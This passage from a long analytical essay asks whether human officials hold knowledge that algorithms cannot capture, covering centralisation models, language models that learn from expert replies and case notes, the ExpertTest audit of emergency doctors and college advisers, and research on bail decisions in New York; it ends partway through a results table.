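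A system that learns from examples still needs data that contain the relevant clues, though. If an examiner relies on a tremor in the claimant's voice and the system gets only transcripts, it cannot learn to do what she does, however many transcripts it is trained on. The obstacle is that nobody recorded the sound, whether or not she can describe it. The system also needs enough similar cases, which may not exist for a rare illness.

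A learning system also needs a target to train on. If it learns from the examiner's decisions, it will copy her mistakes along with her skill. If it learns from outcomes, it will often lack data, because past decisions determine which outcomes are observed (the selective labels problem). These difficulties are serious, but they vary from one decision to the next, and none of them follows from an expert's inability to put her knowledge into words.

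Polanyi did discuss computers. He thought that cybernetics, the science of control in machines and living things, could not generate thought and feeling, because we know a mind only by dwelling in many details of behaviour that we cannot list. He added that we would rightly refuse to credit a machine with thought or feeling even if it reproduced a mind's outward actions perfectly. An agency could agree with all of this and still automate its decisions, because it wants the machine to give the right answer on each claim, and giving an answer is an outward action. Someone who objects to a decision-maker without feelings, even when every answer is right, is giving a value-based reason.

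### Who should be in control when knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's conclusion once AI can carry local knowledge to the centre. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a franchise. First, the three agree on who will own the cafés. Then each puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and divide the proceeds.

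They divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which pays each of the three parties the average of what its arrival adds across all the orders in which they could arrive. The two managers cannot work together without headquarters. In half of the orders, a manager arrives before headquarters, and her effort then earns something only if she owns her café. In one order out of six, she arrives just after headquarters and before the other manager. In the remaining third, she arrives last, when everything is already available, so ownership makes no difference.

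Two numbers decide which kind of ownership gives a manager more reason to make an effort. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is at least 1 and measures how much more her effort yields when both cafés are run together. *Local autonomy*, α, lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the yield she could get without headquarters. Let v be what a little extra effort adds when she works with headquarters and one café. The part of her reward that depends on ownership is then

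- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and
- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own.

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds.

Suppose a manager could get a fifth of the yield alone, so that α is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6. If λ is 1.8, she gains 0.30v from extra effort under central ownership and about 0.27v under local ownership, and central ownership is better. If λ is 1.5, she gains only 0.25v under central ownership and the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might still be better if headquarters' additional effort outweighs what the manager holds back.

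All this assumes that headquarters can use the local knowledge. Suppose instead that it cannot, and that a café is worthless without someone who knows its neighbourhood. If headquarters owns both cafés and has reached agreement with only one manager, the second café adds nothing. The multiplier drops out, and the manager's reward under central ownership falls to v/6. Under local ownership it is still v/6 + αv/2. Headquarters has the same incentives either way.

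So if the knowledge cannot be transferred, the parties jointly do better when the managers own the cafés (the model's Proposition 2). In the example, the manager gains 0.17v under central ownership and 0.27v under local ownership, and no increase in λ changes that. When AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own it together with the café, and the earlier condition applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to process the information it receives. With ten similar sites and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can process information from only five of them needs a multiplier of about 2.5 before central ownership is guaranteed to be better in the model. If it can process information from all ten, a multiplier of about 1.25 is enough. AI therefore helps headquarters both by moving knowledge to it and by letting it use more of that knowledge.

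Proposition 2 assumes that the knowledge cannot be transferred, which is the point in dispute. It therefore cannot establish a principled defence of the person on the spot, even though it holds however valuable coordination is. It also concerns central and local control, and humans or software could exercise either.

The model does explain why people might hide what they know. Once headquarters has both the café and the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, she has nothing to fall back on in a negotiation. Public officials do not own their offices or share the proceeds, so the result applies to them only loosely. Still, Australian aged-care assessors whose observations cannot change a classification may have less reason to keep observing closely.

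### What still favours local control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions under which local control would survive. People are often better than machines at reading a face or a voice, so decisions that depend on such signals should stay with whoever perceives them. Machines trained on past data may fail in rare cases and predict unusual tastes badly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these human advantages to shrink as AI improves, and note that their inquiry assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work.

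Distance and delay also favour local control, though not necessarily by humans. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Finally, the law may require a human to decide, or people may want one to, for instance in criminal sentencing. This last condition concerns V and does not depend on what anyone knows.

Retailing shows that an apparent need for local feel can disappear quickly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that in the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a central expert system and used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. A shopkeeper might have called these decisions a matter of experience, but the company's co-founder said it had taken decision-making out of the stores altogether.

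In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also flow from the centre to local decision-makers. He notes that a franchise's headquarters has a great deal of tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI made headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock alone, and might not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but think the centre will keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

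Goldfarb's point suggests that a benefits agency could use AI to give the assessor in the claimant's kitchen the specialist knowledge of doctors and lawyers at head office. She would combine it with what she sees on the visit, so formalising knowledge would make her more useful. The argument about replacing officials tends to miss this use. How far it happens depends on who gets the technology, and Goldfarb expects it to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did.

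*Context Engineering*, an essay by cpwalker, who works on AI for lawyers, objects that in the model knowledge is either stuck or fully transferred, with no loss on the way and no upkeep afterwards. The essay imagines a start-up that accepted risky contract terms for three years in order to grow. A language model that reads the full contract history will treat those terms as the company's standard. Somebody who lived through that period has to say which contracts to ignore, because the contracts don't contain that information.

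The obvious reply is to train the model on the experts' corrections. cpwalker answers that such training captures knowledge at one moment while the business keeps changing, but concedes that this objection fails if the training can keep up. Either way, the obstacle is expense, because the lawyer who remembers those three years can write a paragraph about them, and the company can pay for a new one whenever its policy changes. The case for keeping her is therefore cost-based, and it gets stronger the faster things change.

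### What systems have learned from experts and case files

Some of the best evidence on tacit knowledge comes from tutoring. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used 700 online conversations between tutors and primary-school pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake in mathematics. Expert teachers had written down how they would respond to each mistake. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, examples of these replies alongside novices' replies, and asked it to write out the steps the experts were following. They compared the result with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

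They then tested the guides on a final sample of 456 people who had never tutored mathematics, split into five groups. Some saw the guide the model had drawn from the experts' replies, some saw the guide from the interviews, some saw one the model had written without any conversations, and some saw none. Novices who saw the guide drawn from the experts' replies scored closer to the experts than those who saw the experts' own account from the interviews. The same guide also improved GPT-4o's own replies.

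This is direct evidence against the claim that no system can learn what experts cannot state. The model even put into words some of what the experts had left out. Cho and colleagues checked and concluded that it was not just copying the experts' style, although much of what it learned was how experts phrase a reply. The model needed enough examples, some freedom over the form of the guide, and sufficient ability to begin with.

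But the experts in this study saw only the same few lines of conversation as the model, while an assessor in someone's home has much more information. The scores also measured how useful, caring and human a reply seemed, not whether a pupil learned anything. GPT-4o rated the replies, with experienced tutors as a check.

Research on case files bears on the other half of the problem, which is how to get the facts into the system. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a Canadian child welfare agency whose caseworkers record their discussions, the services they deliver and their observations of each family. The agency wanted to know, for example, why some cases took longer than average, and the researchers explored what they could learn from the notes using language models. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) used a language model to assess whether child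 welfare notes recorded any progress towards a goal in the family's plan. *Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025) used language-model summaries of outreach workers' notes to predict whether clients would later be placed in housing.

Older software could do little with such notes because it needed facts in fixed fields. The assessor who had to enter "no foot problems" for an amputee could now type a sentence, and a language model could process it. This removes many of the cases where a human had to make the decision because the form was too crude.

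The system still depends on what staff choose to write. For *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), researchers asked practitioners what a useful note contains. The practitioners mentioned the reason for the contact, what the client reported, what the worker did, how the client responded, any barriers, the next steps and the link to earlier notes. They did not mention the worker's own hunches. They also said that real notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, and that some workers record much more than others. A system may therefore have far more information about some workers' clients than about others'.

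Workers may also have reason to leave things out of their notes. According to *The Accuracy Trap*, child welfare notes can serve as evidence in court. A caseworker with a vague suspicion about a parent might therefore hesitate to write it down, yet still act on it by visiting sooner. A better language model could not recover the suspicion from her notes, but her record of visits might reveal some of it. This is one reason to learn from what experts do as well as from what they write.

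Researchers have also not settled what form the captured knowledge should take. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) proposes combining prose with explicit limits on each judgement and a list of the organisation's unanswered questions about values. *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (2026) aims to represent the commitments that shape how an expert interprets a case, but so far it is a theoretical framework with no standard method for finding those commitments in interviews or records.

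A system that reads a caseworker's note correctly may still decide the case less well than she would. To find out whether she still has relevant information that the system lacks, an agency has to test statistically whether her decisions help predict outcomes once the system's information is taken into account.

### Judgement about the question itself

The strongest recent defence of human judgement in organisations, Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap*, puts less weight on facts and skills than on the ability to question the task. It argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even when it predicts better than people do. On this view, a rational organisation has to notice when its categories no longer fit, see a problem in a new way, and ask whether its target is worth pursuing, and optimising a fixed target does none of this.

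Much of Jemielniak's evidence supports weaker conclusions. For example, an American healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Cost was a poor choice of target, and a better measure of illness would help. In another example, a welfare system turned away homeless people because its form required a fixed address. The lack of a fixed address is easy to record, and the agency needed only to let applicants enter it.

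Jemielniak also cites experiments in which people with automated aids overlooked problems that the aid had not flagged. These experiments are a good reason to worry about how automated aids affect human judgement, but they do not show that this judgement cannot be formalised.

The harder argument draws on the organisation theorists Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who held that organisations often discover what they want while deciding. If people form a goal only by arguing over it, nobody holds it beforehand, even tacitly, so there is nothing yet to record. A system that learns from past decisions would learn the aims that the organisation is about to give up, as the start-up's old contracts illustrate on a small scale.

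Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, a reply to Jemielniak, objects that real organisations seldom meet this ideal. Human routines at NASA suppressed the warning signs before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Research on organisational learning has long found that organisations correct their errors without changing their norms. Przegalinska adds that a collection of failures shows how to design better systems but proves nothing about AI in general. The reply also objects that Jemielniak never says what makes human judgement "genuine" in a way that no algorithm could approximate.

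Algorithms can also prompt the questioning that Jemielniak values, because they make an organisation's past decisions easier to compare. cpwalker describes feeding hundreds of sales conversations to a language model, which found that one group of customers kept describing the same unmet need. Each salesperson had known only part of this, and nobody on the team had noticed the pattern. The company changed its priorities in response.

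Przegalinska concedes that narrow AI systems, as organisations now use them, cannot check whether a problem is framed correctly. This is true of a scoring model with fixed inputs. A language model that reads a whole case file can report that the form does not suit the case, if asked. Testing would have to show whether it detects this as often as a good official does, and the official's record may turn out to be poor.

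Noticing that an aim is wrong is also different from having the right to change it. A system might conclude, with excellent reasoning, that a disability agency should accept more mistaken awards in order to pay dying claimants sooner. A minister or legislature would still need to adopt the new aim. Someone who insists that only people may do this is objecting on grounds of authority, and would still object if the system knew everything the minister knows.

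## Testing whether the human knows something the system does not

Comparing an official's accuracy with the software's can't rule out that she knows something useful. She may be less accurate and still have information that no software could get from the recorded data. If she is more accurate, she either has information the software lacks or makes better use of the same information.

### Why a less accurate human can still add information

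Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an invented example. An outcome Y depends on a recorded fact X, a fact U that only the human sees, and chance:

Y = X + U + ε₁

X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, and U anywhere between −1 and 1. The chance term ε₁ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The software sees only X, so its best prediction is X itself. The human sees both facts but considers only whether each is positive or negative, and she is inconsistent from case to case. Her prediction is

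Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

where sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and ε₂ is her inconsistency, also with a variance of 1.

The software's average squared error is 1.33, of which 1 comes from chance and 0.33 from not having U. The human's is 2.67, of which 1 comes from chance, 1 from her inconsistency, and 0.33 each from her crude use of X and of U. If we measure the payoff by the reduction in squared error, K is 0.33 and E is 1.67, so the software alone does better than the human alone.

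Suppose a second human ignores U and predicts sign(X) + ε₂. His average squared error is also 2.67, because ignoring U happens to add exactly as much error as using it crudely. The two people are equally accurate, but only the first can help the software. If the software takes the first person's prediction, subtracts sign(X) and adds a quarter of the remainder to its own prediction, its error falls from 1.33 to about 1.21. Doing the same with the second person's predictions would make the software slightly less accurate.

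### How ExpertTest works

Alur and colleagues designed a procedure, ExpertTest, that can tell these two people apart without anyone recording U. Its null hypothesis is that the human's prediction and the outcome are independent given X:

Y ⟂ Ŷ | X

In other words, someone who already has the recorded facts can't guess the outcome any better by learning what the human predicted. The test has five steps.

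1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Calculate the human's loss on these cases, for example the number of wrong predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two predictions, so that each case gets the one she made for the other. Then calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.
5. Find the share of shuffled datasets that have a lower loss than the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is approximately the p-value.

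If the human used only X, any difference between her predictions for two cases with the same X was due to chance, so shuffling those predictions should not systematically make them less accurate. If shuffling nearly always makes them less accurate, she was telling apart cases that look the same in the data. A p-value of 0.02 means that someone with no information beyond X would do this well about 2 percent of the time.

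The test doesn't require a model of how the human thinks or a particular algorithm to compare her with. Any algorithm that uses only X has no basis for distinguishing two identical records, so a positive result applies to every such algorithm. Alur and colleagues tried the test on simulated data from their example, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs. At the usual 5 percent threshold, it detected the human's use of U in 94 percent of trials. When they also matched cases on U, so that she had no hidden information, it gave a false positive in 3 percent of trials.

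### An example with 20 pairs

Suppose an agency asks an aged-care assessor to write down after each home visit whether she expects the client to go into hospital within six months. Nobody acts on her forecasts. The agency later finds 100 pairs of clients with identical forms.

In 80 of these pairs, she made the same forecast for both clients, or both clients had the same outcome. Swapping her forecasts in such a pair leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so these pairs provide no evidence. In each of the other 20, she expected only one client to go into hospital, and only one did. She picked the right client in 15 of these 20 pairs.

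If she knew nothing beyond the form, each of the 20 pairs would be a coin toss, and the chance of 15 or more heads would be 21,700 out of 1,048,576, or about 0.021. This is a one-sided sign test, which is equivalent to shuffling when the forecasts are yes-or-no. The agency would normally conclude from this result that she had used something missing from the form. With 14 correct pairs, the probability would be 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

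The result does not depend on whether a missed hospital stay is worse than a false alarm. Swapping a correctly ordered pair adds one of each mistake, and swapping a wrongly ordered pair removes one of each. The agency can therefore run the test before anyone has agreed how to weigh the two mistakes.

### Emergency-room doctors

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency-room doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which turns nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and two blood tests, into a number from 0 to 23. Under American and international guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can go home.

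The researchers recorded an adverse outcome if the patient needed an urgent procedure in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. They counted a decision as correct if the doctor admitted a patient who had an adverse outcome or discharged one who did not.

| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those with an adverse outcome | Sent home, of those without one |
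|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than a simple cut-off at 1 would have, because they admitted nearly everyone who might be in danger. A hospital that judged them on accuracy alone might conclude that they added nothing.

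The test, however, showed that the doctors were using something besides the nine inputs to the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, 44 pairs differed in both decision and outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had distinguished the two patients correctly (p < 0.001).

The extra information the doctors used need not have been private. The score rounds blood-test results into a few bands, but a doctor could have read the exact figures, which software could also use. Alur and colleagues checked this by matching patients on the unrounded figures. In the 1,000 closest pairs, the doctors had 36 of 42 the right way round, so rounding does not explain the whole result. But age is not one of the nine facts, and a doctor could have passed the test by considering age, which every hospital already stores.

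The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. Alur and colleagues argue that this is a small problem, because a specialist, rather than the emergency-room doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs a procedure. But only admitted patients can have the procedure, and some people who went home may have recovered without one that a specialist would have given them in hospital. In that case, admission itself raised the number of adverse outcomes, which makes the doctors look better informed than they were. The problem is worse in bail decisions because of the selective labels problem.

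### Cases that no algorithm can tell apart

Exact matches become scarce as more facts are recorded. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, found that even with nine simple facts per patient, 2,893 of the emergency-room patients fell into 669 groups with identical records, and most of the groups had only a handful of people.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, deal with this by grouping cases that no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully distinguish. A group S qualifies if, for every algorithm f of that type,

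|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. This means that within the group, the algorithm's predictions have almost no linear relationship with the outcomes. If the human's predictions do vary with the outcomes there, she is contributing something that none of those algorithms can.

The human may have information that the algorithms lack, or she may be combining the same information in a way that none of the chosen algorithms can. She has private information only in the first case. In the second, the agency may just need a better algorithm. For chest X-rays, Alur, Raghavan and Shah found that algorithms were at least as accurate as the humans on average, but that human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients. The researchers could identify these patients in advance.

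The 2024 emergency-room analysis reduced the 669 groups to seven by using small decision trees, which sort patients using at most three questions in a row. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups, but only slightly on average. When the researchers added these decisions to the predictions for 724 patients they had set aside, the average squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The doctors helped most in one group. Consulting them only for that group would have automated 86 percent of decisions but caught 97.4 percent of adverse outcomes, short of the 99 percent that guidelines call for.

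### College advisers

The aged-care assessor in the example only made forecasts, but many officials act to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to this situation using records from Georgia State University. The university had randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 to either ordinary advising or a programme with specially trained advisers, regular reviews of each student's degree plan and software that flagged students at risk. After six years, the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7 percent.

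That trial measured the effect of the whole programme, so it cannot show how much the advisers' judgement contributed. To investigate this, Schechtman and colleagues looked only at students in the programme. Removing incomplete records left 424 students and 3,507 meetings. At each meeting, advisers had recorded which of 20 standard actions they took. The researchers matched students whose records were similar at enrolment, then tested whether each action was associated with that term's grades or with returning the next term.

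The analysis also had to cover negative relationships between advisers' actions and student outcomes. Adverse outcomes should be more common among patients for whom a doctor predicts them, but a student whom an adviser recognizes as struggling and helps may still do worse than average. Five actions passed after a correction for running many tests.

| Adviser's action | What it went with | Corrected p-value |
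|---|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | High grades more often | 0.040 |
| Asking the student to book an appointment | High grades less often | 0.040 |
| Correcting the student's schedule | High grades less often | 0.050 |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | High grades less often | 0.050 |
| Recommending a schedule | Returning next term more often | 0.040 |

These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers may have used extra knowledge to target about two-thirds of their actions. That figure is better read as an upper limit for those five types, because a relationship for a type of action does not show that advisers used extra knowledge every time they took it. All five results were also close to the significance threshold, and no first-year action predicted whether a student would graduate in four years.

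The choice of X is a bigger weakness. The researchers matched students on what the university knew at enrollment and left out data that changed each term. An adviser could have passed the test just by looking up last term's grades, which the university's software could also do.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of X, actions and outcomes alone can never establish this kind of expertise. They define an action as showing expertise only if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something outside X, and it helps more because of that something. An action and an outcome can be correlated because the action changed the outcome, because both depended on a hidden fact, or both, and the records may be identical in each case. For example, students who ask for help choosing next term's courses probably already intend to return, whatever schedule the adviser recommends.

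The advisers' written comments help fill this gap. One adviser arranged classes close together for a student whose health made walking difficult. Another recommended inspiring courses to a student who was at college mainly because of pressure from their father. Neither fact would normally appear in enrolment data. But of the 166 reasons advisers gave for asking students to book an appointment, 109 were low engagement. This usually meant that the student had not booked a meeting or had missed one, which a booking system could detect.

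### Imperfect matches and small samples

If pairs are poorly matched, an assessor who has only read the form can appear to know something the system does not. Suppose two clients in a pair differ slightly in age, and the assessor uses this to predict correctly that the older one will go into hospital. She appears to have told two identical cases apart, but she used a difference recorded on the form.

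Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three recorded facts and an expert who used nothing else. When they forced all the cases into 250 pairs, the test wrongly found hidden knowledge in every trial. They also prove that the probability of a false positive is at most

α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(N + 1)

where α is now the chosen threshold, L is the number of pairs and N is the number of shuffles. For a perfectly matched pair, a fair coin is the right way to decide whether to swap. For an imperfect match the right coin is slightly biased, and ε is the largest such bias in any pair. With a threshold of 5 percent, 100 pairs and 1,000 shuffles, a bias of only 0.001 raises the guaranteed limit to about 15 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but an agency should check how close its matches are before trusting a positive result.

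The test can easily miss real knowledge when the sample is small. In another simulation, where every pair differed in both prediction and outcome, 150 pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting an expert who ordered 60 percent of them correctly. With 25 pairs, the expert had to order about 75 percent correctly to have the same chance of being detected. Only pairs that differ in both ways count, and most real pairs don't. In the emergency-room data only 44 in 1,000 did, and at that rate an agency would need about 3,400 matched pairs to get 150 that count. A negative result from a few hundred files is therefore weak evidence that officials know nothing extra.

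### From extra information to a reason for keeping the human

A human's information can improve a prediction without changing which choice is best. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting the human equals the average loss from keeping the software's choice after learning the human's information. That value is zero if the information never makes another choice better.

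Suppose that failing to admit a patient who needs hospital care is five times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Then it is best to admit anyone whose risk is above one in six. If the software estimates a risk of 40 percent, and the doctor's examination would change this to either 20 or 60 percent, the patient should be admitted either way. The examination is informative but has no value for this decision. If the software estimates 20 percent, and the examination would change this to 10 or 30 percent with equal probability, the examination is useful because a patient at 10 percent should go home. If an unnecessary admission counts as a harm of 1, the average harm at 10 percent is 0.5 from sending the patient home and 0.9 from admission. The examination reduces harm by 0.4 half the time, or 0.2 per patient on average, before counting the doctor's time.

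Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When a correct diagnosis and a correct all-clear were equally valuable, consulting a radiologist tended to be most useful in the cases where the radiologist most improved the prediction. When a correct all-clear was worth five times as much as a correct diagnosis, 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition had no estimated decision value in any case, even though the radiologists' knowledge was the same in both calculations. In terms of the inequality, a positive ExpertTest shows that U exists and that the human responds to it, but K may still be zero.

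A positive result also does not mean that the human should have the final say. In the example with X and U, letting the human decide gives an average squared error of 2.67, while software that uses her prediction as one of its inputs can reduce this to 1.21. An agency that wants her information may do better to ask for her prediction than to let her override the software.

The test also cannot show that the information is impossible to record. Alur and colleagues suggest that emergency-room doctors may ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine facts in the score. A hospital could add this question to its form, collect new cases, match patients on the answer as well and run the test again. If the doctors no longer did better than chance, and the sample was large enough to detect an advantage, the hospital would have formalised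 the knowledge that mattered. If they still did better, the hospital could ask them what else they had noticed and add that too. However many times the doctors passed, the next addition might still capture what they knew, so passing supports a cost-based reason for keeping them but cannot establish a principled one.

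## Reading past decisions and overrides for knowledge, preference and error

ExpertTest is easiest to run when officials write down forecasts that nobody acts on. Most agencies record only what their officials decided, and a decision depends on what the official wanted as well as what she expected to happen.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a man until his trial, and the judge jails him. She may have known something the algorithm didn't, such as a court officer's report that the man had threatened a witness. She may have agreed with the algorithm about the risk but minded a missed court date more than its designers did. Or she may have made a mistake, such as assuming that anyone with an out-of-state address will flee. In the inequality, the first explanation adds to K and the third adds to E. The second concerns an omitted payoff, or perhaps only the judge's own wishes. The court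 file looks the same in all three cases, and more than one explanation may be true.

### Omitted payoffs and missing outcomes in bail decisions

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal publication 2018), using bail decisions in New York City. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases and asked whether it would have made better release decisions than the judges did. The judges never saw the algorithm, so they overrode it only hypothetically.

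The first obstacle to identifying errors in past decisions was omitted payoffs, which are goals the decision-maker had but the analysis leaves out. If a judge releases a high-risk man because he would lose his job in jail, anyone who assumes that she cared only about risk will count the release as a bad prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in court, that Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail decisions partly because the law lets a bail judge consider only risk.

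Even so, researchers describe the legal aim differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that New York judges had to consider the risk of flight or rearrest. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, mention only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. If researchers count only missed court dates, a judge who also worries about rearrest will seem to make mistakes.

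Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other objectives. In their simulations, the algorithm reduced crime and racial disparities at the same time, so a concern for racial equality could not explain why the judges did worse. The gains also held when the researchers allowed for judges favouring defendants who had jobs or were married. Such checks can cover only the objectives that researchers think to test.

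The second obstacle was selective labels. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Filling the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who have the same record can mislead. *The Selective Labels Problem*, which also uses bail as its example, points out that released defendants are not a random sample. If a judge jails the people who seem unstable in court, they will be riskier than their records suggest, and an algorithm that would have released them will look safer than it is. This bias in the algorithm's favour grows as the judge's private information becomes more useful.

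Researchers can use differences between judges to get around the problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the release rate of the most lenient fifth of New York judges was nearly 25 percentage points higher than that of the least lenient fifth. Defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average, even in characteristics that nobody records.

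Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 8 miss court. An algorithm then selects the 20 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90 to be jailed as well. The lenient judge released the remaining 70, so their outcomes are known. If only 5 of them missed court, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

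However, the lenient judge still chose the first ten people jailed, so this comparison tests only how well the algorithm picks the next 20. It also cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the most lenient judges jail. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under different assumptions about how much the unrecorded facts mattered.

They found that stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest. In simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Judges were especially likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

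The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the recorded facts, and it did better than the judges. If the judges had departed from their usual habits because of good private information, the model should have done worse, because it lacked that information. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat noise as signal.

Other algorithms may do less well against judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that many American courts use. The tool misclassified more defendants than judges alone did, and its cash bail recommendations were needlessly harsh. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on Ben-Michael and colleagues' methods, describes selective labels as the core problem those methods address.

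### Which assumptions let records reveal a mistake

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions. Rambachan, in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022, final version 2024), objects that pooling requires strong assumptions. All the judges must have the same preferences and private information, and their preferences must not depend on who the defendant is.

Rambachan instead takes one judge at a time and asks whether any combination of preferences and private information could explain her decisions if her beliefs about risk were accurate. If one could, nobody can show from the records that she made mistakes. Without further assumptions, such an explanation always exists, for either of two reasons.

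- She may care about every recorded fact for its own sake. If she jails low-risk people of one kind and releases high-risk people of another, she may simply mind jailing the second kind more.
- She may have perfect private information. If nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, perhaps every one of them would have fled.

More data of the same kind would not rule out either possibility, so Rambachan needs two assumptions. The first is that some recorded facts affect the judge's prediction but not how much she minds a wrongful detention or a missed court date. A defendant's history of missing court is a plausible example. The second is a limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been, and researchers can get this limit by comparing judges.

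The limit comes from comparing judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 young defendants with clean records and releases 96, of whom 8 miss court. Even if the 4 she jails would all have missed court too, at most 12 of the 100 would miss it if all were released. A second judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 80, of whom 7 miss court. At most 5 of the 20 she jails would therefore have missed court, so their average risk is no more than 25 percent.

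Suppose the second judge also releases some young defendants who have often missed court before, and 40 percent of them miss it again. If she cares about age but not about past absences for their own sake, she should apply the same risk threshold to both groups. But no single threshold fits her decisions, because releasing people with an average risk of 40 percent implies a threshold of at least 40 percent, while jailing people with an average risk of 25 percent or less implies one no higher than 25 percent.

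Her private information cannot explain this. Given everything she knew, some of the people she released must have had a risk of at least 40 percent, and some of those she jailed must have had a risk of 25 percent or less. She could have done better by jailing some of the first group and releasing some of the second.

In symbols, let x₀ stand for the facts that may affect her preferences and x₁ for those that affect only her predictions. For every value of x₀, her decisions can be free of systematic mistakes only if

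highest μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ lowest μ̄₀(x₀, x₁).

μ₁ is the rate of missed court dates among the people she released, μ̄₀ is the upper limit on that rate among the people she jailed, and each side ranges over all values of x₁.

### The New York results

Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges who decided the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, a total of 243,118 cases. Splitting all the recorded facts into yes-or-no categories would have left about four cases for each combination, so they grouped defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. They then repeated the test under different assumptions about what mattered to the judges.

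| Facts that may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who failed the test | Judges who failed after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

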